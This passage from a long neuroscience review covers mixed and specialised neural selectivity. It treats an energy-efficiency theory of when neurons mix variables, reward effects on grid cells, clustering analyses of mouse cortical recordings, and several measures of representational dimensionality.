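This result still holds when the weights are taken into account. For a given strength of encoding, the penalty on the weights is smallest when different variables occupy perpendicular directions in activity space, which separate neurons guarantee. Adding a weakly active mixed neuron to a pure population hardly changes this penalty at first, so any reduction in firing is a net benefit.

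Even with a corner missing, the population that uses the least energy in this example keeps some pure neurons for each variable and adds neurons for the sum. A sum neuron alone can't encode both variables, and a second neuron for their difference would need a baseline of 2, because the combination of −1 and 1 still occurs. Replacing the pure pair with a sum neuron and a difference neuron of the same overall strength would raise the energy from 3.5 to 4.

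### How large the missing corner must be

For any number of variables, let s̄ be each variable minus its average, with its sign chosen so that the lowest value is no farther from zero than the highest. Dorrell and colleagues prove that the best population is entirely pure if and only if every possible set of weights w (with at least two of them nonzero) satisfies

(min w·s̄)² + Σ wⱼwₖ · cov(sⱼ, sₖ) > Σ (wⱼ · min s̄ⱼ)²

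where the first sum runs over all ordered pairs of different variables. The left side is the squared baseline of a mixed neuron, corrected for any correlation between the variables. The right side adds up the squared baselines of the pure neurons that could replace it. A single set of weights that breaks the inequality is enough for some mixing to pay. The value of λ drops out.

The condition also has a geometric form. Each trial is a point on a plot with one axis per variable, and the variables are "sufficiently spread" if a rubber band stretched around the points would enclose a particular ellipse, which depends on the variables' lowest values and their covariances. In the example the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, and a square with all its corners encloses it. The schedule with the missing corner cuts the square along the line s₁ + s₂ = −1, which passes only 0.71 from the centre, so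 part of the circle lies outside. If the correlation stays at zero, a straight cut across this corner leaves every neuron pure until it reaches s₁ + s₂ = −1.41, beyond which mixing becomes worthwhile.

An earlier theory from some of the same researchers relied on statistical independence, meaning that knowing one variable gives no information about the other. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, proved that efficient linear neurons with non-negative firing rates each respond to one variable if the variables are independent. Independence is sufficient for specialising because it lets the extremes occur together, but it isn't necessary. In both schedules above, the variables are far from independent. Knowing one gives 0.81 of a possible 1.56 bits of information about the other in the first schedule and 0.87 in the second, yet only the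 second favours mixing.

Even a strong correlation need not cause mixing. Suppose only the four corners occur and the variables have a correlation of 0.9, so each of the two corners where they disagree appears on 2.5 percent of trials. The best candidate for mixing, a neuron for the difference between the variables, would use 4.2 units of energy, while the pure pair would use 4.

### Tests on trained networks

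In linear autoencoders, the inequality correctly predicted which datasets would produce mixed neurons, while a standard measure of statistical dependence did not. Removing a single critical data point turned a pure population into a partly mixed one.

The proof doesn't cover nonlinear networks, so Dorrell and colleagues tested for broader trends in them. One network took an image with a single lit pixel as input and output which of nine regions the pixel was in ("where") and its position within that region ("what"). The activity of the 25 middle-layer units could not go below zero, and the training penalised both activity and weights. When all 81 combinations occurred, some units encoded "what" and others "where". In networks without these constraints, units mixed the two.

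The researchers then removed combinations from the training set. Removing one from a corner changed little, but removing more from the same corner produced mixed units. Removing combinations along the diagonals did not produce mixed units, even when this included one from each of the four corners. Repeating some images correlated the variables without excluding any combinations, and caused less mixing than removing corner combinations to create the same amount of statistical dependence. A nonlinear autoencoder with three variables and a network trained on realistic images showed the same pattern.

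Recurrent networks, whose units feed back to one another, gave the researchers a different way to remove a corner. They trained these networks to produce two oscillations at once. If one oscillation is exactly twice as fast as the other, the values follow cos(t) and cos(2t). Whenever the slow one reaches −1 the fast one is at 1, so they are never at their lowest together, and the networks mixed them. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the pair eventually comes arbitrarily close to every combination, and the networks kept them separate. A ratio such as 3 to 2 leaves gaps, but no corner large enough to matter, and again the networks kept the oscillations apart. (For these ratios Dorrell and colleagues have a proof only in special cases.)

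As a further test, the researchers trained "student" networks to imitate "teacher" networks whose internal activity they controlled. Removing the corners from the teacher's activity made the student's units mix, but changing the correlations while keeping the corners did not. Making the corners rare also caused mixing, though more gradually. This departs from the exact theorem, in which a combination counts fully no matter how rarely it occurs.

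This oddity arises because the theorem assumes perfect reconstruction. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed errors and made one of four corners appear on only 1 percent of trials, the network could save energy by getting that corner wrong, and it mixed. An animal's brain presumably saves energy in a similar way. "Can occur together" must therefore mean "occur together often enough to be worth representing", but the theory gives no general figure for how often that is.

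### Rewards and the brain's map of space

The main biological application is to the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. Some of its neurons, called grid cells, fire when an animal is at any of many places in a room that form a hexagonal lattice. They are among the best examples of cells that seem to encode position alone, so it was a surprise when two 2019 experiments found that rewards affect them.

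Boccara, Nardin and colleagues (2019), in *The Entorhinal Cognitive Map is Attracted to Goals*, trained rats to find three rewards hidden in new locations on a board each day. Between 80 and 90 percent of grid cells had at least one firing location that moved significantly towards a reward. The effect was strongest for firing locations closest to a reward and hard to detect beyond about 30 centimetres. Statistical controls showed that changes in the rats' paths, speed or heading did not explain the movement.

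Butler, Hardcastle and Giocomo (2019), in *Remembered reward locations restructure entorhinal spatial maps*, compared rats foraging freely with rats performing a spatial memory task. According to Dorrell and colleagues, the rewards in this experiment rotated the lattices but the cells still encoded only position, whereas the cells that Boccara's team recorded came to mix position with reward.

Whittington and colleagues had attributed the difference to whether reward and position were independent. Dorrell and colleagues object that reward and position were not independent in either experiment, since even Butler's team rewarded some places much more often than others. But rewards in Butler's free-foraging experiment appeared at random places, so every combination of position and reward was possible. With Boccara's three fixed sites, many combinations never occurred on a given day.

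To test this explanation, they trained linear recurrent networks to track their own position and their displacement from a reward. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, and in the others it was in one of two fixed places. The networks used separate units for position and displacement whenever some of the rooms had randomly placed rewards. Units mixed the two variables only when every room used the fixed places.

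The simulations fit the explanation, but the two experiments contrast less clearly than the theory requires. Butler, Hardcastle and Giocomo report that the maps "restructured to incorporate a learned reward location", which also made position easier to decode near the reward. Nautilus' *Goals and Rewards Redraw the Brain's Map of the World* likewise presents the two experiments as agreeing that reward training deformed the grid. The experiments also used different apparatus and tasks, so the joint range of reward and position is only one of several possible causes of any difference between their results.

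The explanation also works only if the neurons adapt to the range within a day, because Boccara and colleagues moved the rewards every day, and over a few weeks a rat would have met many more combinations than in one session. The recordings partly support this, because the grid changed during a day's learning. But firing locations were still clustered around the old rewards the next morning, so the adaptation outlasted the conditions that would justify it.

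*Don't Cut Corners* (2024), an earlier version of the work by Dorrell's team, makes a similar argument about two studies of working memory in prefrontal cortex that disagreed about whether the brain stores different memories along perpendicular directions. It attributes the disagreement to a difference in which combinations of items the animals had to remember. This too is an after-the-fact explanation, since neither study was designed to test it.

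### Neurons that only look mixed

According to the theory, correlated variables can have separate neurons, so an experimenter who leaves one of those variables out of the analysis will mistake the neurons that encode it for mixed ones. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated but could occur in any combination. Each unit encoded one object. When the researchers left one object out of the analysis, the units that encoded it appeared to respond to both of the others.

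Even when the experimenter has measured all the relevant variables, analysing them one at a time can also make a neuron look mixed when it isn't, because the variables are correlated. *INTENSE* (2026), a method for finding which behaviours a neuron's activity reflects, attributed about 40 percent of apparent mixed selectivity in its hippocampal recordings to correlations among the behaviours. The rest remained after correcting for them. Dorrell and colleagues likewise expect many entorhinal neurons to be truly mixed, including cells that combine position and velocity to update the map as the animal moves.

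### What the energy argument leaves out

The exact results apply to linear neurons that have to reproduce a list of variables, whereas Rigotti, Fusi and Miller's argument is about tasks such as exclusive-or, which need nonlinear mixing. Linear mixing can save energy, but it can't explain the high dimensionality of the prefrontal recordings. The nonlinear networks trained by Dorrell and colleagues show that a missing corner in the variables' joint range can also produce nonlinear mixing when the task doesn't need it, but they don't show how much of the mixing in prefrontal cortex arises this way.

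When Whittington and colleagues gave deep networks data that required nonlinear processing, the networks mixed the variables in their early layers and separated them in later ones.

The restriction to linear neurons matters even when the task is only to reconstruct the variables. The theorem published by Whittington and colleagues omitted this restriction, and a correction to their paper gives a counterexample with two independent variables. Two of its four neurons respond to the positive and negative parts of the variables' sum, and the other two do the same for their difference. Each neuron can stay silent half the time instead of maintaining a baseline. This fully mixed code uses two thirds of a unit of energy, half as much as the best linear code. Four neurons that split each variable separately into positive and negative parts would use the same amount, so neither arrangement is more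 efficient in this case.

The result also depends on how energy is measured. If energy is measured by the total number of spikes instead of the sum of squared rates, a mixed neuron and a pair of pure neurons use the same amount when all the corners are present. In the first schedule above, for example, the mixed neuron averages 2 spikes and the two pure neurons average 1 each. Mixing still saves spikes when a corner is missing, but specialising no longer has an energy advantage. The model also leaves out noise, which can make nonlinear combinations worth the neurons they require.

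Two extensions add further conditions. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, consider variables that are already mixed when they reach the network. Overlap between their input patterns can make the best population mix when it would otherwise have specialised, or the reverse. An experimenter would therefore need to know how the variables are mixed in the input, as well as their range. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) reports that similar constraints produce neurons that each represent a single variable when there are enough neurons, and distributed codes when there are too few.

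Johnston and Fusi (2026) offer a rival account of how the input decides between mixing and specialising. In *When and why modular representations emerge*, they find that networks trained on complex (for example, context-dependent) behaviour develop specialised groups of units only when their input is low-dimensional. Both this account and the rule about range could be true, because the first concerns the behaviour a network has to produce and the second the variables it has to preserve. To apply either theory, researchers first have to decide which variables the neurons represent, a problem that also affects the interpretation of the orbitofrontal groups.

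### Changing the joint range and little else

The two schedules in the table could be used as the conditions of an experiment. Monkeys would see a shape that varies in two artificial properties, each with three values, and report both properties on every trial. One group would train with all four corners present and the other without the low–low corner. Both groups would see five combinations, with the same frequencies for each property, no correlation between the properties and nearly the same statistical dependence. Both would also follow the same rule for responding, so the flexibility argument gives little reason to expect a difference between them.

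The energy theory predicts that more neurons in the second group will respond to both properties. These neurons should fire more as either property increases, because mixing in that direction no longer requires a large baseline. Researchers could look for them using only the three corners that both groups see, so that the missing trials would not bias the count, and then swap the schedules to see whether the same cells change. The properties should be ones that the monkey never meets outside the task. Otherwise its earlier experience could fill in the missing corner and make a negative result hard to interpret.

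## Whether neurons within a brain area fall into groups

Hirokawa and colleagues found nine groups of neurons in the rat orbitofrontal cortex, while Posani and colleagues found no groups in most areas of the mouse cortex. Researchers on both sides accept that many neurons respond to several variables, but they disagree about whether the neurons' response profiles (their full patterns of responses across an experiment) form distinct groups or vary continuously. If they vary continuously, any line between "choice neurons" and "reward neurons" is arbitrary. Posani told The Transmitter that a packed conference session on the question in 2023 was surprisingly vehement.

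Neurons can fall into groups even if every neuron responds to several things, and a population without groups can still contain many neurons that respond almost entirely to one thing. Suppose neurons' responses to whisker movements and to a sound follow independent bell curves centred on zero, but the whisker responses vary ten times as widely. If each neuron is plotted as a point, with its whisker response on one axis and its sound response on the other, about two thirds of the neurons will lie within 10 degrees of the whisker axis. Those neurons would look like whisker specialists, although the population forms one continuous cloud.

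### Two ways to plot the same recordings

Posani and colleagues plot the same firing rates in two ways. In activity space, each point is a condition. In what they call "conditions space", each point is a neuron and each axis is a condition, so groups of neurons appear as clusters. Onken and colleagues plotted neurons in much the same way.

It is tempting to assume that grouped neurons must produce few dimensions and diverse neurons many. Kaufman and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, treat clustering and dimensionality as separate properties. With two pictures and two rules, all four combinations are possible. (Dimensionality here is the plain count of directions, without noise.)

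| Population | Groups | Arrangement of the four conditions | Dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the neurons respond only to the picture, half only to the rule | Two | Flat | 2 |
| Each neuron adds the effects of picture and rule, with its own random weights | None | Flat | 2 |
| Each neuron responds to one of the four conditions | Four | Tetrahedron | 3 |
| Each neuron has an unrelated random rate for each condition | None | Irregular tetrahedron | 3 |

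The number of groups does limit dimensionality if the neurons in each group have identical profiles. Real groups are looser, and Posani and colleagues worked out how much this matters. They used the participation ratio, which is high when the variance spreads evenly over many directions. If the groups are of equal size and their profiles are random, its value for a large population is

PRmax = M · k(1 + σ²)² / [1 + M + k(1 + σ²)²]

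where M is the number of conditions and k the number of groups. Each neuron's profile is the sum of a part it shares with its group and a part of its own, and σ is the standard deviation of the second part relative to the first. Posani and colleagues call the result a maximum because any further structure in the profiles would lower it. The table gives some values for 16 conditions.

| σ | Correlation between two neurons in the same group | PRmax, 4 groups | PRmax, 9 groups |
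|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.3 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 7.8 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 14.9 |

Four groups of identical neurons limit the participation ratio, a measure of dimensionality, to about 3. If the neurons in each group share only half their variance, the limit is nearly 8. We can therefore infer little about the dimensionality of the orbitofrontal cortex from the nine groups found there unless we also know how much the neurons vary within each group.

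### Random and partly structured mixing in parietal cortex

An early test for groups used the posterior parietal cortex of rats. In *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making* (2014), Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland had rats judge whether a stream of clicks, flashes or both was fast or slow. They tested whether some neurons specialised in the rat's choice and others in whether the signal was heard or seen.

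Raposo and colleagues measured the angle between each neuron's profile and the profiles most similar to it, then compared these angles with those expected from random profiles. For example, if the profiles of 100 neurons were random directions on a circle, a neuron's nearest neighbour would be 1.8 degrees away on average. If the neurons instead formed four equal groups, each within an arc of 10 degrees, the average would fall to about 0.2 degrees. The researchers found no sign of such groups in the parietal neurons. Sensitivity to choice and sense, and the time course of the responses, seemed to be distributed across the neurons at random.

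They also found that the population's activity varied along different directions while the rat was deciding and while it was moving, so the same neurons could serve both stages. In Medical Xpress' *Some neurons can multitask, raising questions about the importance of specialization* (2014), Churchland said that on this view it was "no longer single neurons making sense of a behavior, but the whole group". But like Blanchard and colleagues' gambling experiment, the test could have missed groups that differ in something the researchers did not measure.

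Zhang, Aflalo, Andersen and colleagues (2017) found an intermediate case in human parietal cortex, reported in *Partially Mixed Selectivity in Human Posterior Parietal Association Cortex*. They recorded from a person with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) who imagined or attempted movements of the left or right hand or shoulder. Responses to hand and shoulder were mixed much as random mixing would predict, so a neuron's response to one was of little use in predicting its response to the other. But left and right movements of the same body part produced related responses, and so did imagined and attempted movements.

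A population like this has structure but may not have groups. Across neurons, responses to the left and right hand are correlated. This correlation stretches the cloud of points in conditions space along one direction but need not split it into separate clusters, so a test for clusters could miss the structure entirely. This affects how to interpret the mouse results, because the test Posani and colleagues use is designed to discount such correlations.

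### Mice turning a wheel

Posani and colleagues analysed public recordings from the International Brain Laboratory, a research consortium. A striped picture appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre for a drop of water. In some blocks of trials, 80 percent of the pictures appeared on the left, and in others 80 percent appeared on the right. When the picture was faint, a mouse could use the block to guess which side it was on. The first preprint, from November 2024, covers 13,733 neurons in 43 areas of the cortex. SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible Than We* (2026) gives a figure of more than 14,000 neurons for the version published in *Nature* in July 2026.

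The team described each neuron by its response to eight variables: the block, the side and contrast of the picture, the mouse's choice, the outcome, the speed of the wheel, whisker movements and licking. They fitted the neuron's activity with a regression,

activity(t) ≈ Σ βᵥ(t) · xᵥ(t)

where the sum runs over the variables, xᵥ(t) is the value of variable v at time t, and βᵥ(t) is the strength of the neuron's response to it. They used a one-second window around the picture's appearance, in steps of a hundredth of a second, which would take 800 coefficients per neuron. Noisy data can't support so many, so the researchers built every β curve out of the same five basic shapes. This technique, reduced-rank regression, leaves 40 coefficients per neuron, plus the shapes themselves.

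Summing each curve over time gave eight numbers, which placed the neuron in an eight-dimensional space. The analysis excluded neurons if the eight variables explained less than an extra 1.5 percent of the variance in firing, beyond what the neuron's average time course explained.

An algorithm called k-means then divided each area's neurons into k clusters. To choose k, the researchers tried every value from 3 to 20 and kept the one with the highest average silhouette score. A neuron's silhouette score is

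(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other neurons in its own cluster and b is its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. If a is 2 and b is 5, for example, the score is 0.6. A neuron halfway between two clusters scores about 0, and one in the middle of a tight, isolated cluster scores nearly 1.

K-means divides any cloud of points into clusters, so a high silhouette score doesn't show that the clusters are real. If points along a line follow a bell curve and we split them at the middle, the average score is about 0.55. The researchers therefore used a null model to estimate the score without groups. For each area, they drew 100 artificial populations from a single Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud with the same number of neurons, the same averages and the same correlations between responses. To distinguish real groups from a single stretched cloud, they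 counted an area as categorical only if its score was significantly higher than those of the artificial populations.

### Three areas with groups

Only about 20 of the 43 areas had the 50 usable neurons the test required. Three of those passed: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and the part of the primary somatosensory cortex that handles touch from the upper limb. Clusters therefore appeared only in primary sensory areas, but most of the primary sensory areas tested had none, including five other parts of the primary somatosensory cortex.

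The clusters also don't match the usual idea of a sensory specialist. In the visual cortex, two of the five mainly reflected the block, two reflected whisker movements, and the fifth combined the picture's side, its contrast and the mouse's choice. Removing variables one at a time showed that reward and whisker movements mattered most in the auditory cortex, and the wheel and the choice in the somatosensory area. Posani and colleagues say the clusters were not well separated even in primary sensory regions, although SciTechDaily describes "strong specialists" there.

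Clustering weakened from sensory to cognitive areas along the cortical hierarchy, which orders areas by their connections. The correlation between an area's position and its clustering score was −0.63. The team suggests that sensory areas inherit groups from their inputs and that later areas mix those inputs.

The regression adds up separate effects, so it can't detect mixed selectivity that depends on a particular combination of variables. A neuron that fires only for a left-hand picture in a left-hand block would appear to respond moderately to each. Posani and colleagues repeated the analysis using average firing rates in 16 conditions, made from two values each of side, contrast, block and whisker movement, which do include responses to combinations. The correlation with the hierarchy was almost the same, at −0.62, but they first compressed the profiles to two dimensions (four in a further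 check), which could have hidden smaller groups.

Many headlines made the stronger claim that most neurons are generalists, including Europa Press' *Un estudio revela que la mayoría de las neuronas son generalistas* (2026) and the Zuckerman Institute's press release, *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*. A test for clusters does not count generalists, as the whisker example shows. Many neurons in the mouse data probably do respond to several things, but a lack of clusters isn't enough to establish that.

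### Groups that appear when areas are pooled

Posani and colleagues next pooled neurons from neighbouring areas that had each failed the test. Clusters appeared in the pooled somatomotor areas, with a score about 7 standard deviations above the null model, and in the pooled medial areas, with a score about 5 above it. None appeared in the pooled prefrontal or lateral areas. Clusters also appeared when the researchers pooled all the areas that had failed individually.

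The team concludes that whole areas specialise while the neurons inside them remain diverse. In the Zuckerman Institute's release, Posani compares this to a voting map with regional blocs that look clear from a distance but mixed up close. Other results support this conclusion. Areas with stronger connections to each other had more similar average profiles (correlation 0.45), and the release says that a neuron's responses showed which part of the cortex it came from with surprising accuracy.

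But pooling also gives the test more neurons, which makes faint groups easier to detect. The distance from the null model grows roughly with the square root of the number of neurons. If nine areas of equal size all contained the same faint groups, and each scored 2 standard deviations above the null model, the pooled score would be about 6. Some of the clustering in the pooled data might therefore come from groups within areas that were too faint for the test to detect in each area alone. Comparing pooled and single areas with the same number of neurons would help tell these possibilities apart.

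Groups of neurons may also cross area borders. *Neural activity profiles reveal overlapping, intermingled subpopulations spanning area borders*, a study of five areas in the mouse sensorimotor cortex, found neurons from every area across most of the range of response profiles, though the areas differed in which profiles were most common. The researchers displayed the profiles with t-SNE, a method that reduces many dimensions to a flat map and can exaggerate the gaps between points, so the map alone is not firm evidence of separate groups.

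Other work in the mouse visual cortex has found no groups. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (2025) trained artificial networks to predict neurons' responses while rewarding them for placing the neurons in clusters. If the neurons form clear functional types, rewarding clustering should improve the predictions or make the clusters more consistent. The results instead supported a continuum among excitatory neurons, the cells that make others more likely to fire. This finding and the clusters that Posani and colleagues found in the primary visual cortex can both be true, since those clusters mostly reflected the block and whisker movements. Neurons can vary continuously in their visual responses and still fall into groups by how behaviour affects them.

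*The geometry of cognition* (2026) describes a similar continuum in the dorsal premotor cortex, a frontal area that helps plan movements, during a task that involved classifying vibrations. Some neurons reflected the category, some the passage of time and some both. Across the population, category and time corresponded to separate directions in activity space, but the individual neurons did not fall into clear groups.

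### Why the title changed

The 2024 preprint was titled *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, but the *Nature* paper is titled *Rarely categorical and highly separable*. The second title fits the results better because only one of the two measures of dimensionality was high everywhere.

The participation ratio of the 16 conditions rose along the cortical hierarchy (correlation 0.75) and was lower in areas with stronger clustering (correlation −0.75). Some areas did not distinguish all 16 conditions. An area that responds only to which side the picture is on, for instance, distinguishes just two. Posani and colleagues repeatedly merged conditions that a linear readout distinguished with less than about two-thirds accuracy. The number of conditions left ranged from 5, in an area that responds to touch on the nose, to 16, in the secondary motor cortex.

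They then measured shattering dimensionality on the remaining conditions. They defined it as the share of random, even splits of the conditions that a linear readout can perform with about two-thirds accuracy, whereas Bernardi and colleagues averaged the accuracy over splits. This share was about 90 percent or higher in almost every area.

Two areas with the same separability score aren't necessarily equally versatile. There are 10 ways to split five conditions as evenly as possible, compared with 6,435 for 16 conditions, but an area gets the same score if a readout can make 90 percent of the splits in either case. The points for five conditions can also span at most four dimensions, so calling an area with only five conditions "high-dimensional" is misleading, even when a readout can separate them in almost every way. *Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the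 cortical hierarchy* (Posani, 2026) includes this qualification, stating that separability is maximal once the analysis accounts for the information each area encodes.

Merging conditions raises the score but does not guarantee a high one. If four distinguishable conditions lay in a row, a readout could tell any pair apart but could perform only one of the three even splits. The two-thirds threshold is a greater concern, because a readout that gets almost a third of trials wrong would pass. That accuracy may be enough to show that the information is present, but it would be a poor basis for a decision.

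The formula also predicted the participation ratio well. Posani and colleagues estimated the number of clusters, their spread and the number of distinguishable conditions in each area, used these in the formula, and compared its predictions with the measured ratios. The fitted line had a slope of 1.03, close to the ideal of 1, though with a standard error of 0.28. The formula assumes that the groups' profiles are random, so the match suggests that the clusters add little structure beyond the grouping itself.

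### Explaining the orbitofrontal conflict

The mouse study found no clusters in the one part of the orbitofrontal cortex it tested, although earlier studies had found groups there in rats and monkeys.

Species alone is unlikely to explain the difference in results, since groups appeared in two very different animals and the mouse orbitofrontal cortex is itself organized by layer.

The choice of null model doesn't explain the difference in results either, because Posani and colleagues modelled theirs on the one Hirokawa's team used. Both compare the data with a Gaussian cloud that has the same correlations. But their measures differ. Hirokawa's test uses the angles between neighbouring neurons and can pick up many small, tight groups. Posani's silhouette score averages over the whole population, so a few such groups might hardly change it.

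Liam Paninski, who co-led the mouse study, suspects that some studies find specialised cells because of how experimenters select neurons. He told The Transmitter that these studies typically lower a single electrode into the brain, which can miss quieter neurons nearby that respond to a range of stimuli. Discarding weak responders can create groups. If neurons' responses to reward follow a bell curve centred on zero and researchers keep only those more than one standard deviation from the centre, they discard 68 percent of the cells and are left with two groups, one excited by reward and one inhibited. But this works best in one dimension. With two equally important variables, removing the weak responders leaves a ring, which has no gaps between groups. Selection could therefore explain two opposite groups more easily than nine distinct ones.

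Posani and colleagues also select neurons, leaving out those that fire fewer than 0.5 spikes per second or respond weakly to the task. They found similar results with different thresholds for response strength.

Statistical power is a more serious problem. Failing to find clusters in an area with few recorded neurons is weak evidence that none exist there. A sample of 50 neurons would include only about five or six from a group that made up a ninth of the population. Hocker et al. and Onken et al. each had more than 500 neurons. Two equally large groups with bell-shaped spreads merge into a single hump unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, and noise in the estimated profiles widens both groups, making them harder to separate. On average, the regression explained 16 percent of the variance in the neurons' activity on held-out trials, so the estimates were probably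 rough for many cells.

The task probably matters most. Hirokawa's groups matched variables, such as confidence and reward size, that the rats had to weigh against each other. The mice got water or nothing, so a group that signalled reward size would have been hard to detect. Their confidence did vary, because some pictures were fainter than others, but it was not one of the eight variables. A regression that adds separate effects would describe a confidence neuron by its responses to contrast and outcome, so it could look the same as a neuron that simply adds those two signals. The analysis of 16 conditions left out choice and outcome because trained mice made too few errors in some conditions.

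Posani and colleagues acknowledge that the mice performed one fairly simple task, which they had often practised far longer than they needed to. They also note earlier work showing that artificial networks need separate populations of neurons for complex tasks but not for simple ones. More demanding behaviour may therefore reveal groups that the wheel task did not.

Tasks involving value don't always produce groups, though. Benjamin Hayden, a neuroscientist at Baylor College of Medicine, told The Transmitter that his team's work on risky choices found a diverse population of neurons, rather than the cluster for abstract value that weighing two outcomes is often thought to depend on.

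### What would settle it

Each team could start by applying its analysis to the other's recordings. If the silhouette test found Hirokawa's nine groups in the rat data, it would be sensitive enough to detect such groups, and the difference would have to lie in the animals or their tasks. If it missed them, the negative results in mice would be weaker evidence against groups. Researchers could also add artificial groups of known size and tightness to the mouse data and see which ones the test detects. They would then know how large or distinct any hidden groups could be when the test finds no significant clusters.

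Researchers would have to record from the same area in the same animals during both kinds of task to separate the effect of the task from that of the species. If the task creates the groups, neurons should cluster when the animal weighs confidence against reward but not when it reports the side of a picture. If the groups are permanent, neurons grouped together in one task should still respond like each other in the other task, even if their responses change between tasks.

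Matching recordings to cell types would test the idea of a permanent scaffold more directly. The Transmitter reports that Posani's team would like to combine its analysis with spatial transcriptomics, which identifies cells in place by the genes they use, but that the tools to match large-scale recordings to molecular profiles don't exist yet. Bugeon and colleagues (2022) made some progress in the visual cortex by relating the genes of inhibitory neurons to how their activity changed with the animal's state. A neuron's position along a continuous genetic axis predicted these changes best. Molecular types may therefore also vary continuously, in which case a neuron's type could predict its responses well even if neurons don't form separate groups.

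To find out whether the results hold in people, Fusi's group is working with Ueli Rutishauser's group at Caltech on human recordings, according to the Zuckerman Institute. Posani and colleagues discuss preliminary brain-scan results from Khosla, Kanwisher and colleagues that resemble the mouse findings, with structure across large parts of the visual system but none apparent within specialised regions. Each point in a brain scan averages over many neurons, so only single-cell recordings can show whether those regions contain groups. Fusi would also like to compare tasks. He told The Transmitter that neurons might respond differently in more emotional, realistic situations, where neuromodulators play a larger part.

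## Whether behaviour depends on the number of dimensions

If mixed selectivity is useful because it adds dimensions to a population's activity, animals should behave differently when that activity has fewer dimensions. This is hard to test, partly because researchers count dimensions in several ways, which can give very different numbers for the same recording.

### Several counts for one recording

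*Dimensionality* (Perich, 2026) separates three of these counts. The ambient dimensionality is the number of recorded neurons. The embedding dimensionality is the number of directions needed to hold the activity. The intrinsic dimensionality is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on the curve or surface where the activity lies. For example, the surface of a sheet of paper folded into an origami crane still has an intrinsic dimensionality of two, but its embedding dimensionality is three.

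Perich's example from the brain is the rat's grid cells. The activity of more than 100 of them occupied about six embedding dimensions, yet it lay on a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface with only two intrinsic dimensions, the same number needed to specify the rat's position on the floor. We would expect six embedding dimensions from idealised grid cells, because a hexagonal pattern is the sum of three waves that cross the floor at 60 degrees to one another. Each wave needs two directions in activity space, a sine and a cosine, so that different cells can peak in different places.

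None of these counts measures how well a linear readout can separate the conditions. Suppose a monkey reaches towards eight targets arranged in a circle, and the eight patterns of activity form a flat ring. Small deviations from that plane could add five more dimensions, each with 1 percent of the variance of either main dimension.

| Measure | Flat ring | Rippled ring |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimensionality | 1 | 1 |
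| Embedding dimensionality | 2 | 7 |
| Participation ratio | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Even splits of the targets that a linear readout can make, without noise | 4 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

The ripples barely change the participation ratio, but they allow every possible split. Whether a real readout could use them depends on the noise and on how many neurons it receives input from. So finding that activity is "low-dimensional" is not enough to show that a readout is limited to a few tasks.

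### Opposite trends in monkeys and mice

Von Nicolai, Brincat and colleagues compared six cortical areas while monkeys categorised motion or colour (*Gradual progression from sensory to task-related processing in cerebral cortex*, 2018). Shapes indicated which rule applied. Activity in the visual areas followed the stimuli closely, while the lateral prefrontal cortex mostly represented what they meant for the task, namely the rule and the categories of motion and colour. Dimensionality fell from sensory to intermediate to frontal cortex. In mice, by contrast, Posani and colleagues found that the participation ratio rose towards cognitive areas.

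The choice of conditions could produce both trends in the same brain, though a difference between species is also possible. Suppose eight colours belong to two categories. A visual area with a separate response to each colour can have up to seven dimensions, while a prefrontal area that signals only the category has one. Dimensionality falls along the hierarchy in this case because later areas discard differences between stimuli. It rises if the conditions are instead 16 combinations of four unrelated two-valued variables, as in the mouse analysis, and later areas bring more of the variables together. A visual area that responds to only two of them distinguishes four conditions, which span at most three dimensions, while a frontal area that mixes all four can have up to 15.

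The result also depends on the measure used. In the mouse data, separability was close to its maximum in almost every area, so that measure alone would have shown little of the trend. A fall in dimensionality also does not mean that mixing becomes rarer. In a working memory task with macaques, Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, found more neurons with nonlinear mixing in the prefrontal cortex than in the parietal cortex.

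Earl Miller, who took part in both the six-area study and the earlier work on high dimensionality in prefrontal cortex, suggested a way to reconcile their results. According to Medical Xpress (2018), prefrontal neurons in the six-area study focused largely on a single dimension, and they may be able to adopt whatever dimensionality a goal requires. This is plausible, but almost any result would fit it unless someone calculates the number of dimensions required in advance.

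Suppose the monkey in the categorisation task has to report the motion category under one rule and the colour category under the other, using the same two responses. Two trials that call for "right" are upward motion with a green stimulus under the motion rule, and downward motion with a red stimulus under the colour rule. Swapping the rules gives two trials that call for "left". Both pairs contain each rule, each motion and each colour once, so, as with exclusive-or, a linear readout of purely additive responses can't get all four right. The brain therefore needs some nonlinear combination of these variables to perform the task, even if most of the variance in prefrontal activity lies along one direction.

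### Before and after training

If animals need the extra dimensions for difficult tasks, training might create them. Dang, Jaffe and colleagues tested this in *Emergence of Non-Linear Mixed Selectivity in Prefrontal Cortex after Training* (2020), using recordings from monkeys that had never taken part in an experiment. At first the monkeys only had to keep looking at the centre of the screen while two stimuli appeared, each followed by a 1.5-second delay. After training, they had to report whether the two stimuli matched, by location in one task and by shape in another.

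The researchers classified a neuron as nonlinear mixed if its response to the second stimulus depended on a combination of what the stimulus was and whether it matched. To estimate dimensionality, they reconstructed the average activity from its strongest directions and chose the number of directions that best predicted held-out trials.

| | Location task, before | Location task, after | Shape task, before | Shape task, after |
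|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear mixed neurons, second stimulus | 6.2% | 12.3% | 5.8% | 6.7% |
| Nonlinear mixed neurons, second delay | 2.8% | 6.2% | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| Dimensionality, second stimulus | 5.7 | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Dimensionality, second delay | 3.3 | 6.3 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

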